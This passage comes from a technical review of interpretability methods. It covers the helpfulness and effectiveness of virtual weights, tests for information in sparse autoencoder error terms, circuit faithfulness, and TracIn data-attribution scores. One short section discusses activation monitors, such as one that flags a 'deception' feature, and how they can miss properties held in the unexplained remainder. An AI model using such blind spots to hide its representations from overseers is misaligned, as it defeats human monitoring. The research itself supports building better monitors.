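Weights that target features need more care, because a weight may matter by keeping a feature switched off. Scoring by slope would give such a weight zero, as attribution patching does for a switched-off ReLU unit. Turner and colleagues avoid this error by recalculating the feature's activity without the weight. Their formula for attention weights needs further approximations, such as treating several appearances of the same token as if they were independent.

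For weights that target logits, the average in the effectiveness formula does not depend on w, so the same pass over the text can give the averages for all of them. Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight from about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation for the other families, so they measured it only for selected weights and random samples.

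### A large weight that only does harm

The largest direct weight from "IN", which points to "utions", is a real case of the "Never" row in the invented example. The first part of its helpfulness formula is always negative and the second part is always zero, so more data from the same text could not make the weight look helpful.

The harm is small because other paths keep "utions" improbable. If the weight were 2 and "utions" had a probability of one in 100,000, each appearance of "IN" would add less than 0.00001 nats to the loss. Turner and colleagues found that the weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. When they sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E", the correct continuation of ACETYLCHOLINE, came second. The other top tokens were also plausible upper-case endings.

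The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to its effectiveness. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some of the feature's most harmful weights remain near the top, among its helpful ones.

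### How help and harm vary with effectiveness

No natural threshold separates effective weights from ineffective ones. Among the direct weights from "IN" to the logits, effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and its logarithm has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a single peak. The median weight is about a third the size of the largest, but about 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one.

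To compare effectiveness with helpfulness across the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights, oversampling the extremes, and measured the helpfulness of each over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. At moderate effectiveness, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. The sample could have missed a rare harmful weight among the most effective, but such weights cannot be common there.

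Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.011 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%, and an increase of 0.070 lowers it by about 7%. Removing weights by size did much more damage at every level. In separate tests of each family, the only exception was the negative weights from features to logits. Performance was much worse with only 1% of the virtual weights left, which is about as many weights as the original transformer has parameters.

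These results are good evidence that most of the virtual weights can be removed together with little effect on the model's performance. They don't show that only a few important weights remain, since even 15% of 331 million is about 50 million.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative average. The positive values added up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ and the negative ones to −1.12 × 10⁻⁵, so the total harm was only about 8% of the total help. The net-to-gross ratio of the scores is therefore about 0.86, which means they cancel much less than the similar counts of positive and negative weights might suggest.

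The help is also concentrated in a small share of the weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights carry 90% of the total positive helpfulness and 13.6% carry 99%. But 2.43% is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Losing a tenth of the help would also raise the loss by a substantial amount. The model's loss is about 5 nats lower than that of uniform guessing, so the increase would be about half a nat if the effects simply added up, though removing harmful weights would offset some of it.

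### Why one weight can need a billion tokens

A single weight's average benefit is hard to measure when the weight helps in some cases and hurts in others. In the third row of the invented example, the weight from X to Y lowers the loss by 0.46 in the tenth of cases where Y is correct and raises it by 0.04 in the rest. The average benefit is 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.15. The investigator needs about 930 appearances of X before the average is two standard errors from zero. Since X appears once in 1,000 tokens, this requires nearly a million tokens.

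The number rises quickly for weaker weights. If a weak weight targets a logit to which the model gives the right probability on average, its helpfulness is about equal to its effectiveness, E. The variance of its effect on the loss is about 2E per token. Over N independent tokens,

z-score ≈ E / √(2E/N) = √(NE/2)

A z-score of 2 therefore requires about 8/E tokens, or about 530 million for an effectiveness of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The least effective 85% of the virtual weights all have an effectiveness below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so they would need at least ten billion. Some weak weights need fewer tokens because the model gives their targets the wrong probability on average, which makes their effect on the loss larger for the same effectiveness. This may explain why tens of percent of the sampled weights had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero after only a billion tokens.

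### Telling negligible from unknown

Turner and colleagues separate tiny effects from poorly measured ones with a region of practical equivalence, a range from −ε to ε within which they treat an effect as zero. A weight counts as helpful only if the whole interval for its effect lies above ε, harmful only if the interval lies below −ε, and practically zero only if the interval lies inside the region. Every other weight counts as uncertain.

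With ε set to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, four invented weights would receive these verdicts:

| 95% interval for helpfulness (× 10⁻⁸) | Ordinary significance test | Region of practical equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 6.0 | Significant | Helpful |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Significant | Practically zero |
| −0.5 to 0.9 | Not significant | Practically zero |
| −3.0 to 5.0 | Not significant | Uncertain |

An ordinary test finds no significant effect for either of the last two weights, because both intervals include zero. Only the interval from −0.5 to 0.9 is evidence that a weight is negligible. The weight with an interval of −3.0 to 5.0 could help by more than three times the limit, so an investigator who drops it is treating a lack of data as evidence that it is negligible.

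The value of ε comes from dividing up what the whole model achieves. Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of log 4,096 ≈ 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss on new text is 3.38. The difference is 4.94 nats, and

4.94 / 331,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per weight

Turner and colleagues call this yardstick naive. They also calculate one for each family, ranging from 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ for attention weights to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for weights from features to logits. The calculation attributes the full improvement of 4.94 nats to the virtual weights, although some of it may come from the error term.

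A bigger problem is that the yardstick is an equal share, so weights that are each negligible by this standard can still matter as a large group. If 232 million weights (70% of the total) each had a helpfulness of 10⁻⁹, each would be far inside the region, but together they could be worth 0.23 nats. Removing the least effective 70% together is more informative. It raised the loss by 0.011 nats, an average of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per weight, which is about 300 times smaller than the yardstick and far too small to measure for most weights one at a time. Helpful and harmful effects could still be cancelling in that average.

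### Interactions that single scores miss

Removing weights one at a time can miss interactions, just as removing components one at a time can. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 4 and its only rival is "utions", which receives 5 from a direct weight, −6 from attention and −6 from the MLP. The rival's logit is −7 and the loss is close to zero. Removing either negative contribution raises the loss by only about 0.007 nats, since "utions" is still improbable. Removing both raises it by 1.31, because "utions" becomes the most likely token. Removing all three contributions raises it by 0.018. The two negative contributions are therefore safe to drop together only if the positive one is dropped too.

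*Matryoshka attribution* objects to the toy study's reference measure for this reason, and instead ranks weights by their effects when many are removed together. At each training step, its method picks at random how many weights to keep, weakens the others and adjusts the ranking to lower the loss. On a replica of the harder toy network, two versions of this method and a gradient method all came close to the best possible ranking by single-weight effects. When many weights were removed at once, one version gave the cleanest results and even put the interference weights in a sensible order, while the other methods handled them poorly. A good ranking by single-weight effects is therefore not always a good order for removing weights together. The version that did best had an advantage because it trains on nearly the same task as the test. The replica is also small, with only 16,384 virtual weights.

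The removal results for the one-layer transformer include interactions, because Turner and colleagues measured the loss after removing all the chosen weights together. The estimates of 2.43% and 13.6% are sums of single effects, so they leave out interactions.

### Weights that matter only rarely

Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so they can miss a weight that is decisive in only a few contexts. A weight that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a billion has a helpfulness of 2 × 10⁻⁹ and would count as practically zero. A sample of a billion tokens would also have a 37% chance of containing no such token.

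One remedy is to look at where a weight matters as well as how much it matters on average. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for individual MLP weights in four small models. They removed a weight, found the positions that accounted for 90% of the total KL divergence, and asked a language model to write a rule describing those positions. They then put the weight back only where the rule applied.

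Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0009, so they account for 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75 and a rule that applied to no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes rules that score well only because they cover nearly every position.

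On text that the language model had not seen, rules reliably passed for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two models trained to have few nonzero weights. In one of these models, a weight mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". In the two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. So some weights have a specific use that an average would not show. These results reveal little about the very weakest weights, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat average changes in loss below about 10⁻⁶ as measurement noise.

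Scores from ordinary text also don't show how much a term matters on unusual inputs. On some inputs, other paths might not outweigh the "utions" weight. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. They think interference weights probably matter less than real ones for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

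### Larger models and better units

Neither score is practical to compute for every weight in a large model. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so a dictionary of 10 million features has about 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues report training dictionaries with tens of millions of features and expect to need billions. They suggest measuring the loss effects of a small sample of weights in a large model and using them to check cheaper scores. This could work, since in the one-layer transformer, effectiveness was quite similar to a modified form of expected attribution.

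Turner and colleagues think that a better basis, meaning the choice of units to connect, matters more than a more accurate score. The number of weights a computation needs can depend heavily on the basis. Suppose that each of 1,000 French tokens slightly raises the logits of all 1,000 French tokens. This takes a million weights between tokens, and every one may be helpful. Adding a single unit for "French text" would achieve the same effect with 1,000 weights into the unit and 1,000 out of it. A better score couldn't reduce the million weights to these 2,000, because scoring can only help select among existing weights.

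Their own results support this view at moderate densities. Keeping only the most effective 15% of weights raises the loss by 0.070 nats, which is 1.4% of the model's 4.94-nat improvement over guessing. An ideal ranking by helpfulness would do only slightly better, since it would need 13.6% of the weights to retain 99% of the help. The argument is weaker at densities of 2% or 3%, where the most helpful weights might preserve much more than the most effective ones do. Turner and colleagues call this possibility intriguing.

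They also acknowledge that some of their transcoder features respond to several unrelated things and that the attention heads probably do too. The harm from the "utions" weight does not depend on how well the transcoder works, because that weight runs directly from one token to another. They did not test an alternative basis, so the existence of a sparser one for the rest of the model is still a conjecture.

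## Testing the unexplained remainder for information

The scores for virtual weights leave out one part of the one-layer transformer, the transcoder's error term. Other feature dictionaries also leave a remainder. For an SAE, it is e = x − x̂, where x is an activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The remainder is a natural place to look for a diffuse signal because it contains whatever the named features miss.

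The remainder may contain features that the dictionary hasn't learned, or structure too dense for a short list of features to describe. It also contains corrections for the SAE's mistakes. If the SAE assigns a value of 2 to a "French" feature on an English text, the remainder includes −2 times that feature's direction. Deleting the remainder would leave a false signal in the model, which could make the model perform worse even if the remainder held no information of its own.

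### Predicting the remainder from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the remainder has a simple relationship to the activation:

1. Run the model on many texts and calculate e for each activation.
2. On part of the data, fit the matrix and constant that best predict e from x.
3. On the rest, calculate R², the share of the variance that the prediction explains.
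4. Fit a separate regression that predicts only the squared length of e.

Since e is a fixed function of x, a flexible enough predictor would always succeed. A linear predictor's success is more informative, because features missing from the dictionary would make e linearly predictable. Suppose the dictionary lacks a "December" feature, whose direction w has length 1 and is nearly at right angles to all the others. The feature's value is then about w · x, so a linear map that sends x to (w · x)w reproduces the missing part.

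Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 activations and open collections of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their summary, about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (length) are linearly predictable. R² varied a lot between individual SAEs, from 0.15 to 0.72 for the vector and, in their main summary, from 0.70 to 0.95 for the squared length, with the lowest values in the first and last layers. In most layers, the activation predicted the length much better than the identity of the token, the number of active features or the model's loss did.

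The phrase "about half of the error vector" is also imprecise. Shi and colleagues point out that the R² for the vector is an average over coordinates, which need not equal the share of total variance explained. Suppose a remainder has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the prediction explains 20% of the first and 80% of the second. The average R² is 0.5, but the prediction explains only 26% of the total variance (2.6 out of 10).

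The SAE's reconstructions in the Gemma models were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage alone doesn't explain the predicted remainder. If the SAE only shrank each activation x, the remainder would be a scaled-down copy of x, with a cosine similarity of 1 to it. The predicted remainder had a similarity of only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues then split the remainder into the part that the linear map predicts, or linear error, and the part it doesn't, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features left less linear error but about as much nonlinear error. This fits the idea that the linear error contains features a larger dictionary can learn. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance in that error unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on linear error,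 and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the split does not cleanly separate missing features from everything else.

Another way to check how much of the remainder consists of missing features is to train a dictionary on narrower text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones of similar size and sparsity, and a linear map could predict less of the remainder. So a good part of what a general dictionary leaves out of medical text is probably learnable. Some of the gain may come from the questions' uniform format, which makes the activations easier to reconstruct.

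O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a medical SAE leaves a smaller, more purely nonlinear remainder than a general SAE. But they also report that more of the activation's variance stays unexplained once the linear prediction is added to the reconstruction. Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a general SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts 60% of that, 12% remains. If a medical SAE leaves 15% and the map predicts 10% of that, 13.5% remains. The medical SAE's total remainder is half as large, but the part that the linear map doesn't predict is slightly larger.

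Being able to predict the remainder e shows that it has structure, but not that the model uses it, because the regression doesn't measure how e affects later layers. Suppose that e is 0.1x in the final layer. A linear map would predict e perfectly from x, but removing e, which leaves 0.9x, would hardly change the logits because the model rescales the vector before computing them.

To test whether each part of the error affects the model's output, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus only the linear or only the nonlinear error. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more than expected. The output therefore depends on both parts, even though the nonlinear part is much harder to predict.

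### Comparing the remainder with a random vector

If the remainder were featureless noise, leaving it out should do no more damage than any other change of the same size. The test has four steps:

1. Replace x with x̂ at one layer and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
2. Calculate the length of e.
3. Add a vector of that length in a random direction to x, and measure the divergence again.
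4. Repeat with many random directions and many tokens, and compare the averages.

Engels and colleagues cite a comparison of this kind that Gurnee made with SAEs for GPT-2 small. On two million tokens, substituting the reconstruction in the residual stream caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as substituting the random vectors. The reconstruction was still more than twice as damaging when only one token was changed instead of all of them, so the gap did not come from errors accumulating across the text. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The damage varied widely between tokens, with many reconstructions about as harmful as a random change and others far worse.

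A random direction is a weak comparison, though, because most directions may have little effect on a model's output. Suppose later layers read only 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. A random vector has about 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. The KL divergence from a small change grows roughly with the square of the change, so a remainder of the same length with 20% of its squared length there would cause about three times as much divergence, even if it contained nothing specific about the text.

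Later work supports this explanation. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in two follow-up studies that replaced the random vector with one pointing along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. Removing the remainder is therefore about as harmful as an equally large change in a direction along which activations naturally vary. This is good evidence that the remainder is not evenly spread noise, but it doesn't show that omitting the remainder is unusually harmful, or what information, if any, the model takes from it.

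A closer control would subtract a different token's remainder, rescaled to the same length. If removing the activation's own remainder does more damage, the remainder must be related to that particular input. If the damage is the same, the test is inconclusive, because the other token's remainder can add false information.

### Probing the remainder for a known property

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from a model's activations. To find out whether the remainder contains a particular property, an investigator can proceed as follows:

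1. Choose a property with known labels, such as whether a statement is true.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the activation, the reconstruction, the remainder, and the reconstruction and remainder together.
3. Tune each probe separately and test it on new prompts.
4. Repeat the procedure with control labels, for example by giving each word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word appears.

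A probe's accuracy on the control labels shows how much it can achieve by memorising words. If a probe on the remainder is right 80% of the time about the property and 76% about the control labels, the result is weak evidence that the remainder represents the property. An untrained network is another useful control. Shi and colleagues describe a chess study in which probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 out of 1 for castling rights, probably because these correlate with the move number and the format of the game record.

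A probe can also succeed on the remainder without finding anything new. If the SAE reconstructs a "French" feature with a value of 10 as 9, the remainder contains the missing 1, and a probe can use it to recognise French text even though the dictionary already has a feature for French. A more useful test compares the probe's accuracy on the reconstruction alone with its accuracy on the reconstruction and the remainder together. The remainder is redundant for this property if accuracy stays at 84%, but a rise from 84% to 92% shows that it adds something the probe could not read from the reconstruction.

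Researchers studying SAE errors in Gemma-2-2B found that their method of training probes could change the result. They attributed statements such as "The city of Baku is in Azerbaijan" to either Alice or Bob, then probed layer 19 for the speaker, the presence of the word "not" and the truth of the statement. With a common optimiser at its default settings, probes on the remainder were more accurate than probes on the full activation. The same happened on various other classification datasets. When the researchers used logistic regression on those other datasets instead, accuracy improved throughout, and probes on the full activation were the most accurate.

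The remainder was only about half as long as the activation, and the optimiser seemed sensitive to scale, so the apparent advantage was probably an artefact. The researchers also tried to steer the model's next word towards or away from "True" with the truth probes, and the probe trained on the remainder steered it less well. These experiments do not settle whether the remainder has information that the named features lack.

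### Error nodes in a circuit for verb agreement

Sparse feature circuits test the remainder on a specific task. In this method, which Shi and colleagues attribute to Marks and colleagues, each SAE feature is a node in a graph of the model's computation, and each remainder is an error node. The investigator estimates each node's effect on the task and keeps the nodes with large effects as the circuit. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and MLP layers disrupted it less.

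The researchers who probed Gemma-2-2B examined this result on prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb that follows has to agree with "girls". Let m be the lead of the correct verb form over the wrong one. They measured performance by

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m_circuit is the lead when every node outside the circuit has its average value, m_empty is the lead when every node has its average value, and m_model is the lead in the intact model. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the model. The same formula applies to the model after any other ablation.

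They replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers. They then restored some of the SAE features in later layers to the values they had in the intact model:

| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The "plural subject" feature in layer 18 | Almost unchanged |
| The 25 most important in layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| The 25 most important in each of layers 18 and 19 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
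| The three most important in each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

The error nodes were essential to the task, but restoring a small group of named features was enough to repair the damage from removing them. The remainder therefore probably acts mainly through those features. The experiment does not prove this, because another path may run only through error nodes, and the restored features may compensate for its loss. Removing error nodes from four consecutive layers at a time did the most harm in the middle of the network and little harm when the group started at layer 18 or later. But no set of features could repair the loss of the error node in the last layer.

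The faithfulness scores needed a correction. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean score of 0.833 over all 50,538 prompts. On some prompts, the intact model barely preferred the correct verb, so the score's denominator was close to zero and the scores were extreme. For example, if the correct verb's lead is 0.5 in the intact model, 0.4 in the empty circuit and 0.9 in the circuit being tested, the score is (0.9 − 0.4)/(0.5 − 0.4) = 5. Adding one such prompt to nine that score 0.5 raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.95.

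When the researchers kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model's lead was above 4, the mean fell to 0.526. They used these prompts for the ablations in the table. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest, so even the corrected mean describes few individual prompts. The filter also changed which prompts counted, so the fall is only partly due to correcting the arithmetic. An investigator can keep every prompt by averaging the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. In the example, if the nine ordinary prompts have numerators of 2 and denominators of 4, this gives 18.5/36.1, or about 0.51.

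### Rival explanations for what the remainder does

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the network computes some features gradually over several layers. Partial results might then stay in the remainder until the feature is complete and an SAE can detect it. This would explain why error nodes matter most just before the important features appear, and why restoring those features makes up for the missing error nodes. The simplest version of the hypothesis failed, because restoring the "plural subject" feature alone did nothing.

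Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be spread over several layers without causing an SAE to make errors in any one of them. A half-finished feature is still a pattern in that layer's activations, and an SAE could learn it if it were common and consistent enough. The researchers hoped to test the idea with a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features span several layers, but many of its features never became active, and they could not train it well enough to use. Even if a crosscoder finds a feature in many layers, the feature may have been complete in the first of them and only amplified afterwards.

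Their other hypothesis was that the remainder contains features derived from others. For example, a network may have a direction for "either Alice is speaking or the sentence contains 'not', but not both". Probes detected such combinations more accurately from the remainder than from the reconstruction. But accuracy was high for both, and the probes had been trained with the optimiser that had produced results favouring the remainder elsewhere. The SAE may also omit these combinations simply because they have no clear meaning and the model makes little use of them.

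The remainder might instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The researchers thought this odd, because about a dozen SAEs in consecutive layers would all have to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. Or the damage could come from the SAEs' own mistakes, which the remainder normally cancels. Removing the linear and nonlinear parts of the remainder separately could show which one the task depends on. If only the nonlinear part mattered, SAE mistakes would become a more plausible explanation.

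Engels and colleagues provide a little evidence about the connection between layers. They could linearly predict only 6% to 10% of the total error in a layer from the named features of the preceding layer's components. The remainder is therefore mostly not a simple sum of features that the dictionaries identified one layer earlier. It could still contain derived features, because a linear prediction cannot capture a combination like the one about Alice and "not".

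### What "dark matter" figures measure

Researchers often call the remainder "dark matter" and report how much of it there is. Shi and colleagues show that these reports count different things:

| What is counted | Model | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
| Variance of activations, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% |
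| Influence along paths from input to output | An 18-layer model | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three quarters |

The extrapolated figure comes from a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs of different sizes. For a dictionary with d features, the unexplained fraction is about

0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million. The fitted curve has a limit of 18.6%, but this is not a proven minimum. The last row of the table depends on the judgement of the researchers who wrote the explanations.

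The 39% figure comes from attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Shi and colleagues explain that the graphs replace each MLP with a dictionary and its error nodes, so the replacement matches the original model exactly on that prompt, no matter how much of the computation passes through the error nodes. In the 18-layer model, 61% of the weighted influence ran along paths that avoided every error node. When each layer had its own dictionary, that share was 37%.

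Much of this difference seems to come from the length of the paths. A score for single connections was almost the same in the two versions, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the average path had 2.3 steps in the first and 3.7 in the second. If a path has an 80% chance of avoiding an error node at each of 2.3 steps, it has about a 60% chance of avoiding error nodes altogether. With 78% and 3.7 steps, the chance is about 40%. Both results are close to the reported figures. An explanation that leaves out a fifth of the influence at each step can therefore miss two fifths of the influence on the output.

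None of these figures can be converted into another, because variance is a poor guide to influence. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the vectors for various concepts into two components, one with only 6% to 7% of the variance and the other with the rest. Replacing the small component with another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large component. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. Still, it shows that a remainder could matter a great deal even if it has little variance, or very little even if it has a lot.

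### Monitors that read only named features

Developers can monitor a model through its activations, for instance by flagging inputs that activate a "deception" feature, or audit it by listing its features and looking for worrying ones. Either method may miss a property that the model represents in the remainder or spreads thinly over many features. A probe on the full activation can still find it if there are labelled examples to train it on.

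In the chess study that Shi and colleagues describe, probes on the activations identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98. The best single SAE feature for each property scored only 0.48 on average. An auditor who relied on individual features would have greatly underestimated how much information about the board the activations contained.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, mainly using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. One kind read the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that differed most between the two classes, and the other read the raw activation. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly reduced the average score, although an SAE probe was selected on 14 tasks.

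They had expected SAE probes to do better when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a small set of meaningful features should be harder to overfit, but they found no consistent improvement in any of these conditions. Logistic regression on the raw activation also tended to do better than SAE probes on eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language. Similarly, Shi and colleagues report that simple supervised methods detected concepts better than SAE features did in a comparison over 500 concepts.

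Some early advantages of SAEs shrank or disappeared when the competing methods improved. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE features had seemed uniquely able to reveal misleading patterns in a dataset, but ordinary probes turned out to reveal them too. SAE probes had also looked promising for properties spread over several tokens, but a stronger probe on the raw activations removed much of the gain. Google DeepMind has also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and given SAE research a lower priority.

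Goodfire, an interpretability company, replies that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data, so they may underestimate how useful SAEs are in practice. This criticism is fair for many benchmarks but applies only partly to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested noisy labels and changed prompts. However, they created the noise by flipping labels at random, and eight tasks cover only a small sample of the changes a deployed monitor could encounter.

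These results are strong evidence that a monitor for a known property should not rely on a few named features without comparing them with a probe on the raw activation. They are much weaker evidence about the remainder, because an SAE probe with 128 features also omits thousands of other features, and its accuracy improved as Kantamneni and colleagues let it use more features. To locate the missing information, an investigator would have to train another probe on the full reconstruction. If that probe matched the one on the raw activation, the information would be in features that the monitor had ignored. If it did worse, the remainder would be the more likely source.

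Even when named features are incomplete, they can suggest properties that nobody had thought to label and help people correct a model. Shi and colleagues describe a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions but had learned to rely on gender. A person read the descriptions of the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random features had no effect. Retraining the classifier after the edit raised that accuracy to 89%, close to the 92% reached by a classifier trained on balanced data.

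## Dropping cancelling parameters when tracing outputs to training data

Some explanations trace a model's prediction back to its training examples. These explanations are sums too, and researchers have disagreed in print about whether to drop the parts that cancel. Here they can test the answer by removing the examples that a score picks out and retraining the model, or by planting errors in the data and checking whether the score flags them.

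### How TracIn scores a training example

*Training-data influence* is the effect of a training example on what the model later does with a test example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn, a way to estimate it. When a model takes a training step on example z with learning rate η, the loss on a test example z′ falls by approximately η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. TracIn adds these products over several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints:

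TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_c η_c ∇L(z, θ_c) · ∇L(z′, θ_c)

Training examples with positive scores are called proponents of the test prediction, and those with negative scores are called opponents. The formula is an approximation. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the underlying theory assumes the model trains on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice.

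Suppose a model has two parameters, w and b, and takes one step on two examples together with a learning rate of 0.1. The test example has a gradient of 1 for w and 3 for b:

| Training example | Gradient for w | Gradient for b | Score from w | Score from b | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −4 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

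The step lowers w by 0.2 and leaves b unchanged. The test loss falls by about 0.2, entirely because of w, but b accounts for 86% of the scores' gross total.

### The case for leaving them out

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that parameters like b make influence scores worse. Such parameters barely change during training, but they give most training examples large scores, which makes it harder to tell which examples matter. To find these parameters, they defined a cancellation ratio for a set of parameters W:

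C(W) = Σ_c Σᵢ η_c ‖∇L(zᵢ, W_c)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_(c+1) − W_c‖

The numerator adds the sizes of all the training examples' gradients, and the denominator measures how far the parameters moved. A high value means strong cancellation. In the example, C is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for w and infinite for b. For a single parameter and a single step, as here, C is the inverse of the net-to-gross ratio. For a whole layer, C can be high even when no gradients oppose each other. For example, 100 gradients of length 1 at right angles to one another have a sum of length 10, so C is 100/10 = 10.

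A parameter that does not change can still carry influence. Without A, the step would lower w by 0.3 and b by 0.4, and the test loss would fall by 1.5 instead of 0.2. The difference of 1.3 is exactly what A's score predicts. Over a long training run, however, the remaining examples might return b to its old value, so that removing A would matter much less. Only retraining without A can show whether this happens.

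Yeh and colleagues therefore used a deletion test. They removed a test example's strongest proponents or strongest opponents from the training data, retrained the model and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. Removing proponents should lower that probability, and removing opponents should raise it.

The first test used a small network that sorted news stories into four topics. Its 102 bias parameters had a cancellation ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for its weights. Leaving the biases out of TracIn increased the average fall after removing proponents from 0.036 to 0.065, and the average rise after removing opponents from 0.011 to 0.046. (The paper's text swaps the two labels, but its table gives them correctly.) The biases also supplied more than half of the total gradient size, so the scores may have improved because the biases no longer dominated them, whether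 or not the bias gradients cancelled.

They then calculated the scores from one layer at a time, without the biases:

| Parameters used | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
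| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The two layers with less cancellation gave better scores, and the first layer alone did about as well as all layers together. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to how many examples share each parameter. Only examples that contain a word affect its embedding, while nearly every example affects the last layer.

They also report that the gradients of different test examples are more alike in the last layer (an average cosine similarity of 0.23) than in the first (0.035). This is odd evidence for cancellation, because gradients that point in similar directions add up. At an average similarity of 0.23, the sum of many equally long gradients would be nearly half as long as the total of their lengths. The training gradients may have been less aligned.

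The advantage of the first layer was much larger in BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. For each of 40 test sentences, they removed 10 to 100 training sentences at a time and retrained the model ten times per removal. Removing proponents chosen by word-embedding scores lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for those chosen by last-layer scores. Removing opponents raised it by 0.149 with word-embedding scores and 0.023 with last-layer scores. The gaps between the two layers were similarly large when BERT classified news topics and when it judged whether one sentence follows from another. In RoBERTa, a related model, the gaps were only about 0.03, at most one and a half standard errors.

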